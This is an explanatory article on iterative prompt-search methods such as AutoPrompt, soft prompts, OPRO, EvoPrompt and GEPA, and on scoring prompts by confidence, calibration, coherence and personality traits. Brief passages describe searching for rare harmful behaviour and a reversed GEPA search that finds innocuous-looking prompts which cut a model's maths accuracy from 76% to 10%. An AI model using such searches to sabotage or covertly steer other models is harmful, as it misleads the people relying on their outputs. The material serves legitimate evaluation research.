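# Iterative prompt search to maximise a language model's confidence or a chosen trait

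## What a prompt search is and what it maximises

A prompt search is a procedure that repeatedly changes the instructions given to a language model, scores the model's output under each version, and keeps the highest-scoring versions. Engineers built these searches to replace the trial and error of writing prompts by hand, and most still aim for correct answers to test questions. A smaller group instead tries to maximise the model's confidence in its answers, the consistency of those answers, or how strongly the model shows a trait such as extraversion. These scores can be calculated without an answer key, which makes them attractive but also leads people to disagree about what a high score means.

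A language model takes in a sequence of tokens (words or fragments of words) and assigns a probability to every possible next token. To produce text, software picks one token according to those probabilities, appends it and runs the model again. In *What's the Magic Word?*, Bhargava, Looi and colleagues (2023) distinguish three ways of controlling the result: change the input, change the weights (the numbers inside the network that training sets), or filter and re-rank the text afterwards. A prompt search changes only the input, so any difference between the outputs of two prompts comes from the prompts' wording or from chance in the choice of tokens.

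Bhargava and colleagues searched for short prompts that, when placed before a Wikipedia passage, would make a model produce the passage's true next token. With ten tokens or fewer, they succeeded at least 97% of the time. In some cases, four tokens or fewer turned one of the least likely next tokens into the most likely one. The models were small and are now old, but for any model, finding a prompt that produces an output does not show that the output was likely without that prompt.

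### The objective and the loop

Write Q for the prompt, x for a question, M for the target model (the model whose output the search scores) and s for the score. The search looks for

Q* = arg max over Q of the average, across questions x, of s(x, M(Q + x))

where Q + x is the prompt followed by the question, and "arg max" means the Q that makes the average largest. Dai, Shie and colleagues (2025), in *Profile-LLM*, use this objective for personality traits. *APEX* (2026) has the same objective for task performance, with both the model and the scoring function as black boxes: the search has their outputs to go on and no gradients to follow.

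Nobody can solve the problem exactly, because a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10^47 different ten-token prompts. *A Systematic Survey of Automatic Prompt Optimization Techniques* (Ramnath, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) calls the objective intractable for this reason. Practical methods instead use a loop that finds good prompts but doesn't guarantee the best one. *Automatic Prompt Optimization via Heuristic Search* (Cui, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) divides that loop into initialisation, evaluation, selection and update, and termination.

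In an invented example, a researcher wants to find the prompt that makes a model act as extraverted as possible. She writes four starting prompts and five questions about everyday situations, such as how to spend a free evening in a strange city. The target model answers every question under every prompt, which gives twenty replies. A judge model then scores each reply from 0 to 10 for extraversion. A judge model is a language model that grades another model's output against a written description.

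| Candidate prompt | Marks on the five questions | Average |
|---|---|---|
| "Answer in one or two sentences." | 4, 5, 3, 4, 4 | 4.0 |
| "You are a friendly assistant." | 5, 6, 5, 6, 5 | 5.4 |
| "You are extremely extraverted." | 7, 8, 6, 7, 6 | 6.8 |
| "You are a tour guide who loves meeting strangers." | 8, 7, 9, 6, 8 | 7.6 |

The search keeps the two best prompts and passes them, with their average marks, to an optimiser model, a language model that writes the next candidates. Suppose one of these is "You are a tour guide who cannot bear an evening alone." The target model answers the five questions again, the marks average 8.4, and the new prompt goes to the top of the list for the next round. The search ends after a fixed number of rounds, or when the best score stops rising. Algorithms differ mainly in how they produce new candidates, from swapping single words to rewriting the whole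 prompt.

The researcher should report the prompt's average score on held-out questions, which played no part in the search. If that average is 7.7, she should report 7.7 rather than 8.4, because part of the 8.4 may be specific to the five questions used in the search.

Dai and colleagues ran a loop of this kind with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open model, as both target and optimiser. Each step produced eight new prompts, and the longest searches ran for 25 steps, or 200 prompts. They used 200 questions for the search and 800 others for testing. On a scale from 0 to 1, the model's neuroticism score was 0.163 with no added prompt, 0.434 with a description from a standard personality questionnaire, and 0.870 with the prompt from the search. For conscientiousness, the questionnaire's description already reached 0.918, and the prompt from the search scored only slightly higher, at 0.921.

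Searches that maximise accuracy also separate search questions from test questions, often with fewer search questions. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Prompt Structure Factorization*, gave every method in their comparison the same 50 questions to search on and reported accuracy on separate test sets. Their own method had a low threshold for accepting an edit, requiring at least one more correct answer out of the 50.

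### Three readings of confidence

Accuracy is the most common score, but measuring it requires knowing the right answers. Confidence can be scored without them, but it is ambiguous because researchers measure a model's confidence in three different ways. *Can Multiple Responses from an LLM Reveal the Sources of Its Uncertainty?* (2025) gives a formula for each.

Token probability comes directly from the model's output distribution. The model assigns a probability p to each of the m tokens in its answer, and the usual summary is their geometric mean, exp((1/m) Σ ln p). Two tokens with probabilities 0.9 and 0.4, for example, give √0.36, or 0.6. Taking the mean keeps long answers from scoring lower just because they have more tokens. Entropy, H = −Σ p ln p, measures how widely the probability spreads over all the possible answers, so it is low when the model strongly favours a few of them. It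 is zero when one answer has all the probability, and ln 4, about 1.39, when four answers are equally likely.

Measuring agreement among samples does not require access to the model's probabilities. The researcher asks the model the same question n times, with some randomness in how it chooses tokens, and divides the count of the most common answer by n. To measure stated confidence, the researcher asks the model how likely its answer is to be correct and uses the number it writes.

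The readings can disagree on a single easy question. *Semantic Uncertainty* (Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar, 2023) gives the example of a model that must name the capital of France and assigns "Paris" a probability of 0.5, "It's Paris" 0.4 and "London" 0.1. The entropy over these three wordings is 0.94, but it falls to 0.33 when the probabilities of the two that mean the same thing are added together. If we extend the example and treat "Paris" as one token, its token probability is 0.5. Ten samples would typically include nine that name Paris, so agreement is 0.9. Asked for a percentage, the model might well write 99. The model's confidence in the same correct answer is therefore 0.5, 0.9 or 0.99, depending on the method.

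The two measures can also differ in the other direction. A model that gives the same wrong answer every time has perfect agreement, but *Evaluating Escalation Signals for LLM Routing* (2026) points out that it may still assign a low probability to the words of that answer.

The probability a model assigns to an answer's tokens depends on all the text before the answer, which matters when comparing prompts. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (Kim and Kang, 2026) tested five open models on four question-answering datasets, keeping each answer and its right-or-wrong label fixed and varying only the preceding text. Mean token confidence was 0.149 after the bare question and 0.732 after the prompt that had originally produced the answer. Confidence also separated right answers from wrong ones better after the original prompt, with a right answer scoring higher than a wrong one about 76% of the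 time, compared with 57% after the bare question. Still, a search that maximises token confidence could apparently raise it a great deal without correcting any mistakes.

### Calibration

Calibration is how closely a model's confidence matches the share of its answers that are correct. If a model gives 100 answers at 90% confidence and 90 are right, it is well calibrated at that level. If only 70 are right, it is overconfident by 20 percentage points. Expected calibration error summarises these gaps for a whole test. Researchers sort the answers into bins by confidence, measure the gap between confidence and accuracy in each bin, and average the gaps, weighted by the number of answers in each bin. If the overconfident model also gives 100 answers at 60% confidence and 55 are right, its expected calibration error is the average of 20 and 5, or 12.5 percentage points.

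Current models differ widely in how well their stated confidence matches their accuracy. In *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol gave 123 answers with a stated confidence of 90% or more. Its mean confidence in them was 98.5%, but 82.9% were right. Anthropic's Fable 5 gave 97 such answers, with a mean confidence of 94.5% and an accuracy of 94.8%. In the study's harder "buried" condition, however, Fable 5's accuracy in that range dropped to 88.9% while its stated confidence barely changed, so good calibration in one setting does not guarantee it in another. In *ConfidenceBench* (2026), which compared 15 models on 200 questions, the most accurate model was not the best calibrated.

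Agreement among a model's sampled answers misleads in the same way. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) analysed runs that drew 50 samples per question on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level multiple-choice questions. The older model GPT-4.1 reached at least 80% agreement in 77% of cases, and its majority answer was wrong in 48% of those.

A poorly calibrated score can still be useful. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) had a model estimate its chance of resolving each of a set of open mathematical conjectures. The estimates averaged 0.617, but the model resolved only about 10% of the conjectures. Their order was still informative, because in about 71% of comparisons between a conjecture the model went on to resolve and one it failed on, the resolved one had received the higher estimate. A prompt search needs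 only the order, because it keeps the better of several candidates. But it has to rank prompts, and a score that ranks questions well under one prompt may rank prompts badly.

### Coherence, traits and propensities

Coherence here means agreement among a model's answers to repeats or rewordings of the same question, whether or not the answers are correct. (Some studies use the word for text that is readable and makes sense.) Repeating a question gives the agreement score above, and rewording it is a harder test. In *Same Question, Different Answers*, Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) paraphrased factual and mathematical questions, discarded any paraphrases whose meaning had drifted, and ran 13 models with the randomness switched off. Average accuracy typically moved by no more than five points, but up to 23% of questions changed between right and wrong, and up to 47% of the sets of paraphrases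 drew conflicting answers from the same model.

A search's score can require coherence. Dai and colleagues' neuroticism score of 0.870 counts a question only if the model chose a neurotic option for both the original wording and a paraphrase. They require both because a trait is a pattern of behaviour that is meant to hold across situations, so one gloomy reply is not enough to show neuroticism.

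A prompt that raises a questionnaire score may have raised only the model's tendency to agree, unless the questionnaire balances statements that express the trait with statements that express its opposite. Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026), in *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, gave 56 models a 300-item personality inventory that mixes statements such as "I worry about things" with opposites such as "I keep my cool". A neurotic respondent agrees with the first and rejects the second, while a respondent who favours one end of the scale agrees with both or neither. This response bias accounted for 81–90% of the variation between models, compared with 9–16% of the variation between people.

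Judge models can grade free text, so they don't need a fixed scale, but they make errors too. For *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), six people labelled model replies for violations of a written rubric, with two people labelling each of 90 replies. The judge model agreed with the human labels 86.7% of the time and the humans agreed with each other 88.9% of the time, so by that measure the judge was about as good as another person. However, the check used a fixed sample of replies, while a search keeps whatever the judge scores highest, including anything it overrates.

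Capability is what a model can do, and propensity is how likely it is to behave in a given way under stated conditions. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the difference with a choice between $10 for certain, a 50% chance of $30, and a 1% chance of $500. On average the options pay $10, $15 and $5. Even with perfect arithmetic, a risk-averse model takes the first and a reckless one takes the last, so both miss the second option, which is the best. More capability always helps, but a propensity can be too weak or too strong. The paper therefore models success as a rising curve multiplied by a falling one, which peaks when the propensity is within a certain band. *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (Romero, Li and colleagues, 2026) extends the approach to 28 propensities, including risk aversion, narcissism and the five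 standard personality factors.

Prompt searches make it easy to confuse what a model can do with how it usually behaves. If one prompt in ten thousand makes a model insult its user, the model is capable of insults, but the search's top score doesn't estimate how often it insults people who write ordinary prompts.

### Why people run these searches

A company with thousands of unlabelled questions may want better answers without paying experts to write an answer key. It can search for prompts that maximise confidence or coherence, because it can compute both from the model's output alone. Chatbot makers want a personality that lasts through a conversation, and Dai and colleagues are interested in such chatbots for education, therapy and entertainment. Safety testers want to find harmful behaviour that ordinary questions would rarely trigger. Other researchers, including Bhargava and colleagues,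 mainly want to learn from the winning prompt which inputs a model responds to.

People disagree about the significance of a winning prompt. Some think confidence is a usable guide to prompt quality, so a prompt that raises it will usually bring better answers. Others think the search brings out traits the model already has. Those who worry about harm want the search to find the strongest behaviour a user could meet, however rare. Sceptics think the search itself creates much of what it finds.

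## How the prompt is changed at each step

The oldest methods propose new prompts using the target model's gradients, which measure how the score responds to small changes in the input. This requires access to the model's weights. Most newer methods have an optimiser model rewrite the prompt in ordinary language, and they need only the target model's replies. The examples below return to the extraversion search and its prompt "You are a friendly assistant.", which scored an average of 5.4 out of 10.

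### Swapping tokens with gradients

*AutoPrompt* (Shin, Razeghi and colleagues, 2020) studied what BERT and RoBERTa, two early language models that fill in blanks, had learned in training. It placed the same few "trigger" tokens between every question and its blank. The search changed one trigger at a time and scored the triggers by the log-probability of the correct answer.

Testing a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens at one position would take 50,000 runs per question, so AutoPrompt estimates the results first. A language model begins by converting each token w into a vector e_w, called its embedding. Hold the rest of the prompt fixed and treat the score s as a function of the embedding at one position. If c is the current token there and g is the gradient of s at e_c, a first-order Taylor expansion gives

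s(e_w) ≈ s(e_c) + g · (e_w − e_c)

The terms s(e_c) and g · e_c are the same for every replacement, so their ranking depends only on g · e_w. One forward pass gives the current score, and one backward pass gives g. Multiplying the embedding table by g then ranks the whole vocabulary at once.

The formula assumes that the score changes at a constant rate, which is reasonable only for small moves. For example, suppose embeddings have just two numbers, with e_c = (0.5, 0.2), g = (2, −1) and a current score of −1.2 (a probability of 0.30). A nearby token at (0.6, 0.1) has an estimated score of −0.9 (a probability of 0.41), which is plausible. A distant token at (3, −2) has an estimated score of +6.0, which is impossible because a log-probability cannot exceed zero.

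AutoPrompt therefore uses the estimates only to draw up a shortlist, of between 10 and 100 tokens in most of Shin and colleagues' experiments. It then runs the model with each shortlisted token on a separate batch of questions and keeps the prompt with the highest actual score. *GlitchMiner* (Wu, Gao and colleagues, 2024) makes the estimates more accurate by considering only the 32 tokens nearest to the current one, then tests the eight with the highest estimates. Its score is the entropy of the model's prediction, which it maximises to find tokens that models handle badly. The same method could search for confidence by minimising entropy instead.

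In the extraversion example, the judge's marks have no usable gradient, because the target model first picks discrete tokens and a second model then grades the text. The researcher could instead offer the target model a choice between (A) a party and (B) a book, and use the log-probability of "A", averaged over several such questions. Suppose the starting prompt scores −1.2 and the search is working on the word "friendly". With invented numbers, the shortlist might look like this:

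| Replacement for "friendly" | Estimated score | Score when run |
|---|---|---|
| party | −0.3 | −0.9 |
| Vegas | −0.5 | −0.6 |
| outgoing | −0.7 | −0.8 |
| loud | −0.8 | −1.3 |

"Party" has the best estimate, but "Vegas" has the best real score, so the prompt becomes "You are a Vegas assistant." and the search moves on to another word. The next swap may well break the grammar, since this score doesn't reward ordinary English. (Some later methods add a term for fluency.)

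Shin and colleagues' best triggers for judging film reviews were "atmosphere alot dialogue Clone totally". With them, RoBERTa told positive reviews from negative ones with 91.4% accuracy, compared with 85.2% for a prompt the researchers wrote by hand. *Prompts have evil twins* (2023) tested other garbled prompts by blanking out one token at a time. This generally changed the model's output more than blanking out a token in a natural prompt, so the garbled prompts depended more heavily on all of their tokens.

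Shin and colleagues describe their search as sometimes brittle because it is greedy. A greedy search always takes the best single change available, so it can miss two swaps that help only when made together. The technique is still in use. *ADAPT* (2026) describes the same estimate, followed by the same check, for finding text that activates particular features inside a model.

### Soft prompts

Moving an embedding in the direction of the gradient almost never lands on a real token. In *The Power of Scale for Parameter-Efficient Prompt Tuning*, Lester, Al-Rfou and Constant (2021) used a soft prompt, a sequence of vectors that don't have to match real tokens. They placed these vectors in front of the question's embeddings and adjusted them step by step to raise the probability of the correct answer, while keeping the model's weights fixed.

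The default setup was a soft prompt of 100 vectors, trained for 30,000 steps with 32 examples per step. For T5-XXL, the largest model tested, the prompt had about 410,000 adjustable numbers, compared with 11 billion weights in the model. At that size, soft prompts matched the results of retraining the whole model on SuperGLUE, a set of eight language-understanding tasks, but they worked less well with smaller models.

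The obvious way to read a soft prompt is to look up the token nearest to each vector. Lester and colleagues found that the tokens nearest to a single vector often had similar meanings, such as "entirely", "completely" and "totally", but that the sequence formed by each vector's nearest token made little sense.

Khashabi, Lyu and colleagues (2021) showed in *Prompt Waywardness* that the nearest tokens can also be misleading. They trained soft prompts to solve a task, such as classifying film reviews, while staying close to the embeddings of an unrelated text. They tried 62 texts, some of them instructions for other tasks, on five classification tasks with GPT-2 Large. On four of the five tasks, the nearest tokens overlapped with the chosen text by at least 94%, and accuracy was within about 2% of an unconstrained soft prompt's. A soft prompt could therefore read as an instruction to reverse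 a review's sentiment while making the model classify the review. This can happen because every vector closer to "flip" than to any other token reads as "flip", but those vectors can have very different effects.

Some methods optimise vectors but try to keep the prompt readable. *Hard Prompts Made Easy* (2023) replaces the vectors with their nearest real tokens before calculating each gradient, so the search ends with text. *EmbedGrad* (2025) starts from the embeddings of a written prompt and argues that the prompt keeps its meaning because the final vectors are close to the originals. That evidence is weak, because Khashabi and colleagues' soft prompts also stayed close to a text while making the model do something other than what the text says.

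### Rewriting from a scored history

Researchers who can only send text to a model and read its replies can't calculate gradients. In *Large Language Models as Optimizers*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2023) instead used a language model to propose changes to the prompt, a method they called OPRO (Optimization by PROmpting).

At each step, the optimiser model receives a single text containing three things:

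- the 20 best prompts so far, each with its score, from lowest to highest;
- three example questions with their correct answers, and a marker showing where the prompt will go;
- a request for a new prompt that differs from the old ones and scores as high as possible.

Each run of the optimiser returns one new prompt. The researchers ran it eight times per step, with enough randomness to get varied proposals, then scored all eight and added them to the history. A full search could last 200 steps.

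In the extraversion example, the optimiser would receive the four scored prompts from the earlier table, starting with "Answer in one or two sentences." (scored 4.0) and ending with the tour guide prompt (7.6). It might return "You are a radio host who chats with everyone in the queue." The original prompt, "You are a friendly assistant.", is one of the four, and the new prompt need not share any wording with it.

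Yang and colleagues also tested the parts of this design separately. Listing prompts from lowest to highest score worked better than the reverse or a random order, possibly because models give more weight to text near the end of their input. Leaving out the scores or the example questions made the results worse. The optimiser often repeated one prompt for tens of steps when its sampling had little or no randomness, and it made no use of the earlier prompts when there was too much.

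Writing prompts over several steps also worked better than writing them all at once. When the optimiser wrote 50 prompts in a single step for GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, none beat the starting prompt, "Let's solve the problem.", which scored 60.8% on the test questions. When it wrote eight prompts per step, within a few steps it found "Let's do the math!", which scored 76.3%. The best prompt of the full search, "Take a deep breath and work on this problem step-by-step.", scored 80.2% with Google's PaLM 2-L, compared with 71.8% for the well-known "Let's think step by step." These results are for 2023 models, and current models reason through such problems without being told to.

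Small changes in wording caused large changes in the scores. "Let's solve the problem together." scored 60.5%, and "Let's work together to solve this problem step by step." scored only 49.4%, although it combines the first prompt with the one that scored 71.8%. Such changes can easily mislead an optimiser that relies on patterns in a list of scores. Accuracy was often 5 to 20 percentage points higher on the search questions than on the test questions.

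The method depends on a capable model to rewrite the prompt. *Revisiting OPRO* (2024) found that it was limited when small models did the rewriting, although Dai and colleagues' personality search succeeded with an eight-billion-parameter model. Other researchers train a model specifically to write prompts.

### Evolution by mutation and crossover

*EvoPrompt* (Guo, Wang and colleagues, 2023) adapts its loop from evolutionary algorithms, which keep a population of solutions and create new ones from the best. These algorithms ordinarily change each element of a solution independently, which would turn a sentence into nonsense. EvoPrompt has a language model write the new prompts instead, so they remain readable.

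The genetic version picks two parent prompts at random, with chances proportional to their scores. Among the four extraversion prompts, the tour guide prompt would have a 32% chance on each draw and the lowest-scoring prompt 17%. The language model combines the parents (crossover) and then alters the result (mutation). Combining the tour guide prompt with "You are extremely extraverted." might give "You are an extremely extraverted tour guide.", and mutation might then change "tour guide" to "wedding host". A population of N prompts produces N offspring, and the search keeps the N highest-scoring prompts of the combined 2N.

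The other version imitates differential evolution, an algorithm that combines three existing vectors into a new one, y = a + F(b − c), where F sets the size of the change. The language model finds where two prompts differ and mutates only those parts, keeping the shared parts on the theory that they probably help. It then works the mutated parts into the best prompt so far and crosses the result with another member of the population. The new prompt replaces that member if it scores higher.

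On seven language-understanding tasks with the small model Alpaca-7B, hand-written prompts averaged 71.1%, the genetic version 76.3% and the differential version 77.1%. The differential version also did better when the search began with poor prompts.

Yang and colleagues compared EvoPrompt with their own method, OPRO, on GSM8K. Both versions of EvoPrompt lowered accuracy when started from two generic prompts. Yang and colleagues blamed the lack of example questions, which meant the language model had no information about what task the prompts were for. This explanation is plausible, though they were testing a competitor to their own method and the starting prompts were unusually bare. The differential version did find improvements on another task, where the starting prompts were more specific.

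### Reflective evolution

A score of 5.4 doesn't explain what was wrong with the replies. Yang and colleagues had tried showing their optimiser the questions that earlier prompts got wrong, but it made little difference. Agrawal, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *GEPA*, added written feedback that explains the failures. The name is short for Genetic-Pareto, and the algorithm works as follows:

1. Divide the available questions into a feedback set and a validation set. Score the starting prompt on the validation set and place it in a pool.
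2. Choose a parent prompt from the pool and run it on three questions from the feedback set.
3. Give a language model the parent prompt, the target model's reasoning and answers, the scores and the written feedback, and have it write an improved prompt.
4. Run the new prompt on the same three questions. Discard it if the average score hasn't risen. Otherwise, score it on the whole validation set and add it to the pool.
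5. Repeat from step 2 until the budget runs out, then return the prompt with the best validation average.

The feedback comes from whatever does the scoring. For a program, it could be the compiler's error messages, and for a system that searches Wikipedia, it was a list of the documents it had failed to find. When a system contains several prompts, GEPA edits them in turn.

In the extraversion example, the pool at first contains only "You are a friendly assistant." Suppose it earns marks of 5, 6 and 5 on three questions, and the judge adds comments such as "polite, but plans an evening alone" and "gives advice without showing any enthusiasm for company". The language model might then write:

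"You are a friendly assistant who gets energy from other people. When you suggest how to spend time, prefer plans that involve company, and sound excited about them."

If the marks rise to 7, 8 and 7, the new prompt joins the pool. Unlike the radio host prompt, it is an edit of its parent, and each addition is based on one of the judge's comments. If the judge confused enthusiasm with extraversion, that mistake would therefore go directly into the prompt.

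The "Pareto" in GEPA's name refers to its rule for choosing parent prompts. For each validation question, GEPA finds the highest score that any prompt has achieved and keeps every prompt that achieved it. It then drops any prompt if another scores at least as high on every question and higher on at least one. It picks a parent at random from the rest, with each prompt's chance proportional to the number of questions on which it has the highest score.

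In the earlier table, the tour guide prompt has the highest mark on questions 1, 3 and 5, and "You are extremely extraverted." has the highest on questions 2 and 4. A search that always edits the prompt with the best average would choose the tour guide every time. GEPA would choose the tour guide 60% of the time and "You are extremely extraverted." 40%, because whatever helps the second prompt on questions 2 and 4 may be useful in later prompts. GEPA would not choose "You are a friendly assistant." to edit, because the tour guide matches or beats it on every question.

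Agrawal and colleagues tested this rule on four tasks with the open model Qwen3 8B, keeping the rest of the algorithm the same. Always editing the best prompt raised the average score by 6.1 points, keeping the top four raised it by 5.1, and the Pareto rule raised it by 12.4. In one search, editing only the best prompt produced a single early improvement and no more for the rest of the search.

The main comparison covered six tasks, including competition maths, answering questions using several documents and following precise instructions. The table gives the average test scores.

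| Method | GPT-4.1 Mini | Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Starting prompts | 53.0 | 45.2 |
| Trace | 56.3 | not tested |
| MIPROv2 | 58.7 | 47.8 |
| TextGrad | 59.1 | not tested |
| GRPO | not tested | 48.9 |
| GEPA | 65.2 | 54.9 |
| GEPA with merging | 66.4 | 52.4 |

MIPROv2 searches for good combinations of instructions and worked examples, while TextGrad and Trace also revise prompts using written feedback. GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning, changes the model's weights. It used 24,000 runs of the system per task, while GEPA averaged about 3,900. The prompt optimisers had roughly equal budgets, so GEPA's lead over the others doesn't come from extra runs.

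However, GRPO beat GEPA on the AIME-2025 maths competition, 38% to 32%. That test has only 30 problems, which the researchers ran five times each, so the six-point gap amounts to about two problems. Merging, which combines prompts from two branches of the search, raised GPT-4.1 Mini's average score but cut Qwen3 8B's instruction-following score to 28.2%, below the 36.9% it started with.

### Successors in 2026

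GEPA spends most of its runs on validation, and newer work tries to reduce this. *Explore More, Validate Less* (2026) explores several edits at once and uses 20 full validations where GEPA uses 30. Its variants had the best result on seven of ten combinations of model and dataset, but that count pools the variants, so it doesn't show that any one of them would usually beat GEPA. *AdaGEPA* (2026) varies how the search allocates feedback, and *What Should the Reflector See?* (2026) studies which evidence to give the model that writes the edits.

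*Understanding When Reflective Prompt and Skill Optimization Helps* (2026) examines what GEPA's edits contain. GEPA raised a DeepSeek model's score on MATH-500, a set of maths problems, from 85.2% to 90.8%. A hand-written prompt raised it by two points, which could have been chance. Part of GEPA's gain came from instructions about answer format, such as giving exact values rather than decimals, which made near-miss answers match the answer key. The higher score therefore does not necessarily mean the model became better at maths. The result comes from a single search, and another might have gone differently.

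*Do Agent Optimizers Compound?* (2026) ran GEPA on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of command-line tasks, with GPT-5.5 writing the edits. The prompt grew from 5 lines to 103 after the first phase and 195 after the second. The new text was a series of named lessons for individual tasks, some with details that appeared to come directly from those tasks. The first-phase prompt hurt performance on later tasks. GEPA's standard instructions encourage such task-specific text because they tell the language model to write down all the niche facts it can find about the task.

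To guard against overfitting, *MAS-PromptBench* (2026) keeps the original prompt unless the new one beats it on validation questions when it applies GEPA to teams of agents. This only works if the validation questions differ enough from the search questions to expose the overfitting.

### How the methods compare

| Method | Access needed | Work per step | Result | Tendency to get stuck |
|---|---|---|---|---|
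| AutoPrompt | Weights | One forward and backward pass per question, then one run per question for each shortlisted token | Real tokens, usually garbled | High, because it makes one swap at a time |
| Soft prompts | Weights | One forward and backward pass per example | Vectors with no reliable reading | Lower, because many different vectors work almost equally well |
| OPRO | Replies only | 8 rewrites, each scored on all search questions | Ordinary sentences | High if the optimiser has too little randomness |
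| EvoPrompt | Replies only | One rewrite per member of the population, each scored on all search questions | Ordinary sentences | Depends on the starting prompts |
| GEPA | Replies and written feedback | 1 rewrite and 6 runs, plus a full validation if the score rises | Long, detailed instructions | Lower, because it keeps several kinds of good prompt |

The score also limits which methods can be used. Token probability and entropy have gradients, so AutoPrompt and soft prompts can optimise them, given access to the model's weights. The other three methods can use them too if the model's provider makes the probabilities available. Agreement among samples and stated confidence depend on text the model has produced, which rules out AutoPrompt and soft prompts in their standard forms. GEPA can use any of these scores, but the researcher would have to supply an explanation with the score, for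 example by listing the questions on which the model's answers varied and the reasoning behind each answer.

The methods also differ greatly in how many runs they need. Yang and colleagues scored each GSM8K prompt on about 260 questions, so one OPRO step took around 2,100 runs, more than half the average for an entire GEPA search. This comparison is rough because the tasks were different and one GEPA run can involve several calls to the model. The difference would matter even more in a trait search that uses a judge model to grade every reply.

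Prompts written in ordinary sentences are easier to check than garbled tokens, but their effects can still be surprising. Agrawal and colleagues reversed the score so that GEPA searched for prompts that lowered accuracy while still describing the task correctly. It found one that scattered facts about honey, the Nile and sleeping dolphins among the normal instructions, and GPT-5 Mini's accuracy on AIME-2025 fell from 76% to 10%. In most replies, the model copied the placeholder for the final answer instead of filling it in.

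## The view that a prompt which raises confidence is a better prompt

OPRO, EvoPrompt and GEPA normally rank prompts by checking answers against a key. Supporters of this view argue that when there is no key, a search can rank prompts by the model's own confidence instead. The confidence doesn't have to be well calibrated, because the search only needs it to rank good prompts above bad ones.

One reason to expect a prompt that raises confidence to be a better prompt is that training heavily penalises a language model for giving a low probability to the token that comes next, so its probabilities should end up close to real frequencies. Sorensen, Robinson and colleagues (2022) made this argument for GPT-3 in *An Information-theoretic Approach to Prompt Engineering Without Ground Truth Labels*. They calculated that the model had gone through its training text 1.57 times on average, and cited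 earlier work in which networks were well calibrated after about one pass and lost their calibration when they overfitted. The argument doesn't cover the later training that turns such a model into a chatbot.

Another reason is that a question usually has one right answer and many wrong ones, so a model that is guessing should give varied answers. Zhang, Zhang and Zhao (2024), in *GLaPE*, asked GPT-3.5 each question ten times. On the maths problems of GSM8K, agreement averaged 82% when the most common answer was right and 49% when it was wrong. *Confidence as a Reward* (2025) found that confidence separated right from wrong solutions to maths problems better than two other signals that need no answer key: a judge model's marks and the model's own report of whether its answer was correct. Both results compare answers, but a prompt search has to rank prompts.

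### Predictable prompts

The simplest score measures how predictable the prompt itself is to the model. Gonen, Iyer and colleagues (2022), in *Demystifying Prompts in Language Models via Perplexity Estimation*, suspected that a model performs better when a prompt's wording is familiar from its training. They couldn't check this directly, because exact matches are rare even when the training text is available. Only 9 of their 108 prompts for one task appeared in the training data of OPT, an open model from Meta.

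They used perplexity instead, which is the inverse of the geometric mean of the token probabilities. A perplexity of 10 means the model gave the tokens a probability of about 0.1 on average. They calculated it over the prompt and the question but not the answer, so they needed no labels.

For each task, the researchers wrote 4 to 13 prompts by hand, then expanded them to roughly 100 or more by having GPT-3 paraphrase them and by translating them into other languages and back. On AG News, a task of sorting news articles by topic, the rank correlation between perplexity and accuracy was −0.81 with the largest OPT model, so the more predictable prompts were usually more accurate. But on film reviews and offensive tweets, the correlation was about +0.2, which is weak and in the opposite direction.

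Choosing the three most predictable prompts raised average accuracy over the hand-written prompts by 1.8 percentage points with OPT and by 2.3 with Bloom, another open model. The effect varied widely between tasks, and with Bloom, accuracy rose by 10 points on one news task but fell by 12.5 on AG News.

Perplexity also seems to miss which prompts suit a particular model. OPT and Bloom shared about seven of their ten most predictable prompts for a task, but only about three of their ten most accurate. Predictability apparently depends mostly on how ordinary the wording is. *Improving Probability-based Prompt Selection Through Unified Evaluation and Analysis* (Yang, Kim and colleagues, 2023) later compared 100 prompts on each of 13 datasets and found that the most predictable prompt did no better than an average one.

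Gonen and colleagues limited their claim to readable prompts that describe the task. The claim doesn't cover AutoPrompt's garbled triggers, and a search that can produce any string of tokens may find many more exceptions.

### Mutual information

The model's confidence in its answers is closer to what a search needs. The obvious score is the average entropy of the answers, where lower is better, but a prompt can score well by making the model give the same answer to everything.

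A hypothetical example compares two prompts on a set of yes-or-no questions. Under prompt A, the model answers "yes" to every question with a probability of 0.99. Under prompt B, it answers "yes" to half the questions and "no" to the other half, each time with a probability of 0.9. Ranking the prompts by lowest entropy puts A first, although the model's answers under A don't depend on the questions.

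Sorensen and colleagues avoid this by choosing the prompt with the highest mutual information, which measures how much the question X reduces uncertainty about the answer Y. By definition, it is the average of

log₂ [ p(x, y) / (p(x) p(y)) ]

over all pairs of question and answer. Because p(x, y) / p(x) is the same as p(y|x), the logarithm splits into log₂ p(y|x) − log₂ p(y). The average of log₂ p(y|x) is −H(Y|X), the negative of the average entropy per question. The average of −log₂ p(y) is H(Y), the entropy of the answers taken together. Therefore

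I(X;Y) = H(Y) − H(Y|X)

The researchers estimate H(Y|X) by calculating the entropy of the model's answer to each question and averaging these entropies. They estimate H(Y) by averaging the answer probabilities over all the questions and then calculating the entropy of that average. Both quantities are in bits if the logarithms are base 2.

| Prompt | Entropy per question | Entropy of the averaged answers | Mutual information |
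|---|---|---|---|
| A: always "yes" at 0.99 | 0.08 bits | 0.08 bits | 0 bits |
| B: half "yes", half "no", at 0.9 | 0.47 bits | 1 bit | 0.53 bits |

Under prompt A, every answer is the same, so averaging changes nothing and the two entropies cancel. Under prompt B, the averaged probabilities are 0.5 and 0.5, which gives an entropy of one bit. Confidence still raises the score, because H(Y|X) is subtracted, but only if the answers vary with the questions.

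Sorensen and colleagues tested the score on eight datasets, with 20 hand-written prompts and 500 questions for each. With the largest GPT-3 model, the prompts it chose closed, on average, 90% of the gap between the mean accuracy of the 20 prompts and the accuracy of the best one. The score picked the best prompt on three datasets. It was less reliable with smaller models, and on two tasks where most models barely beat chance, no score could have helped much.

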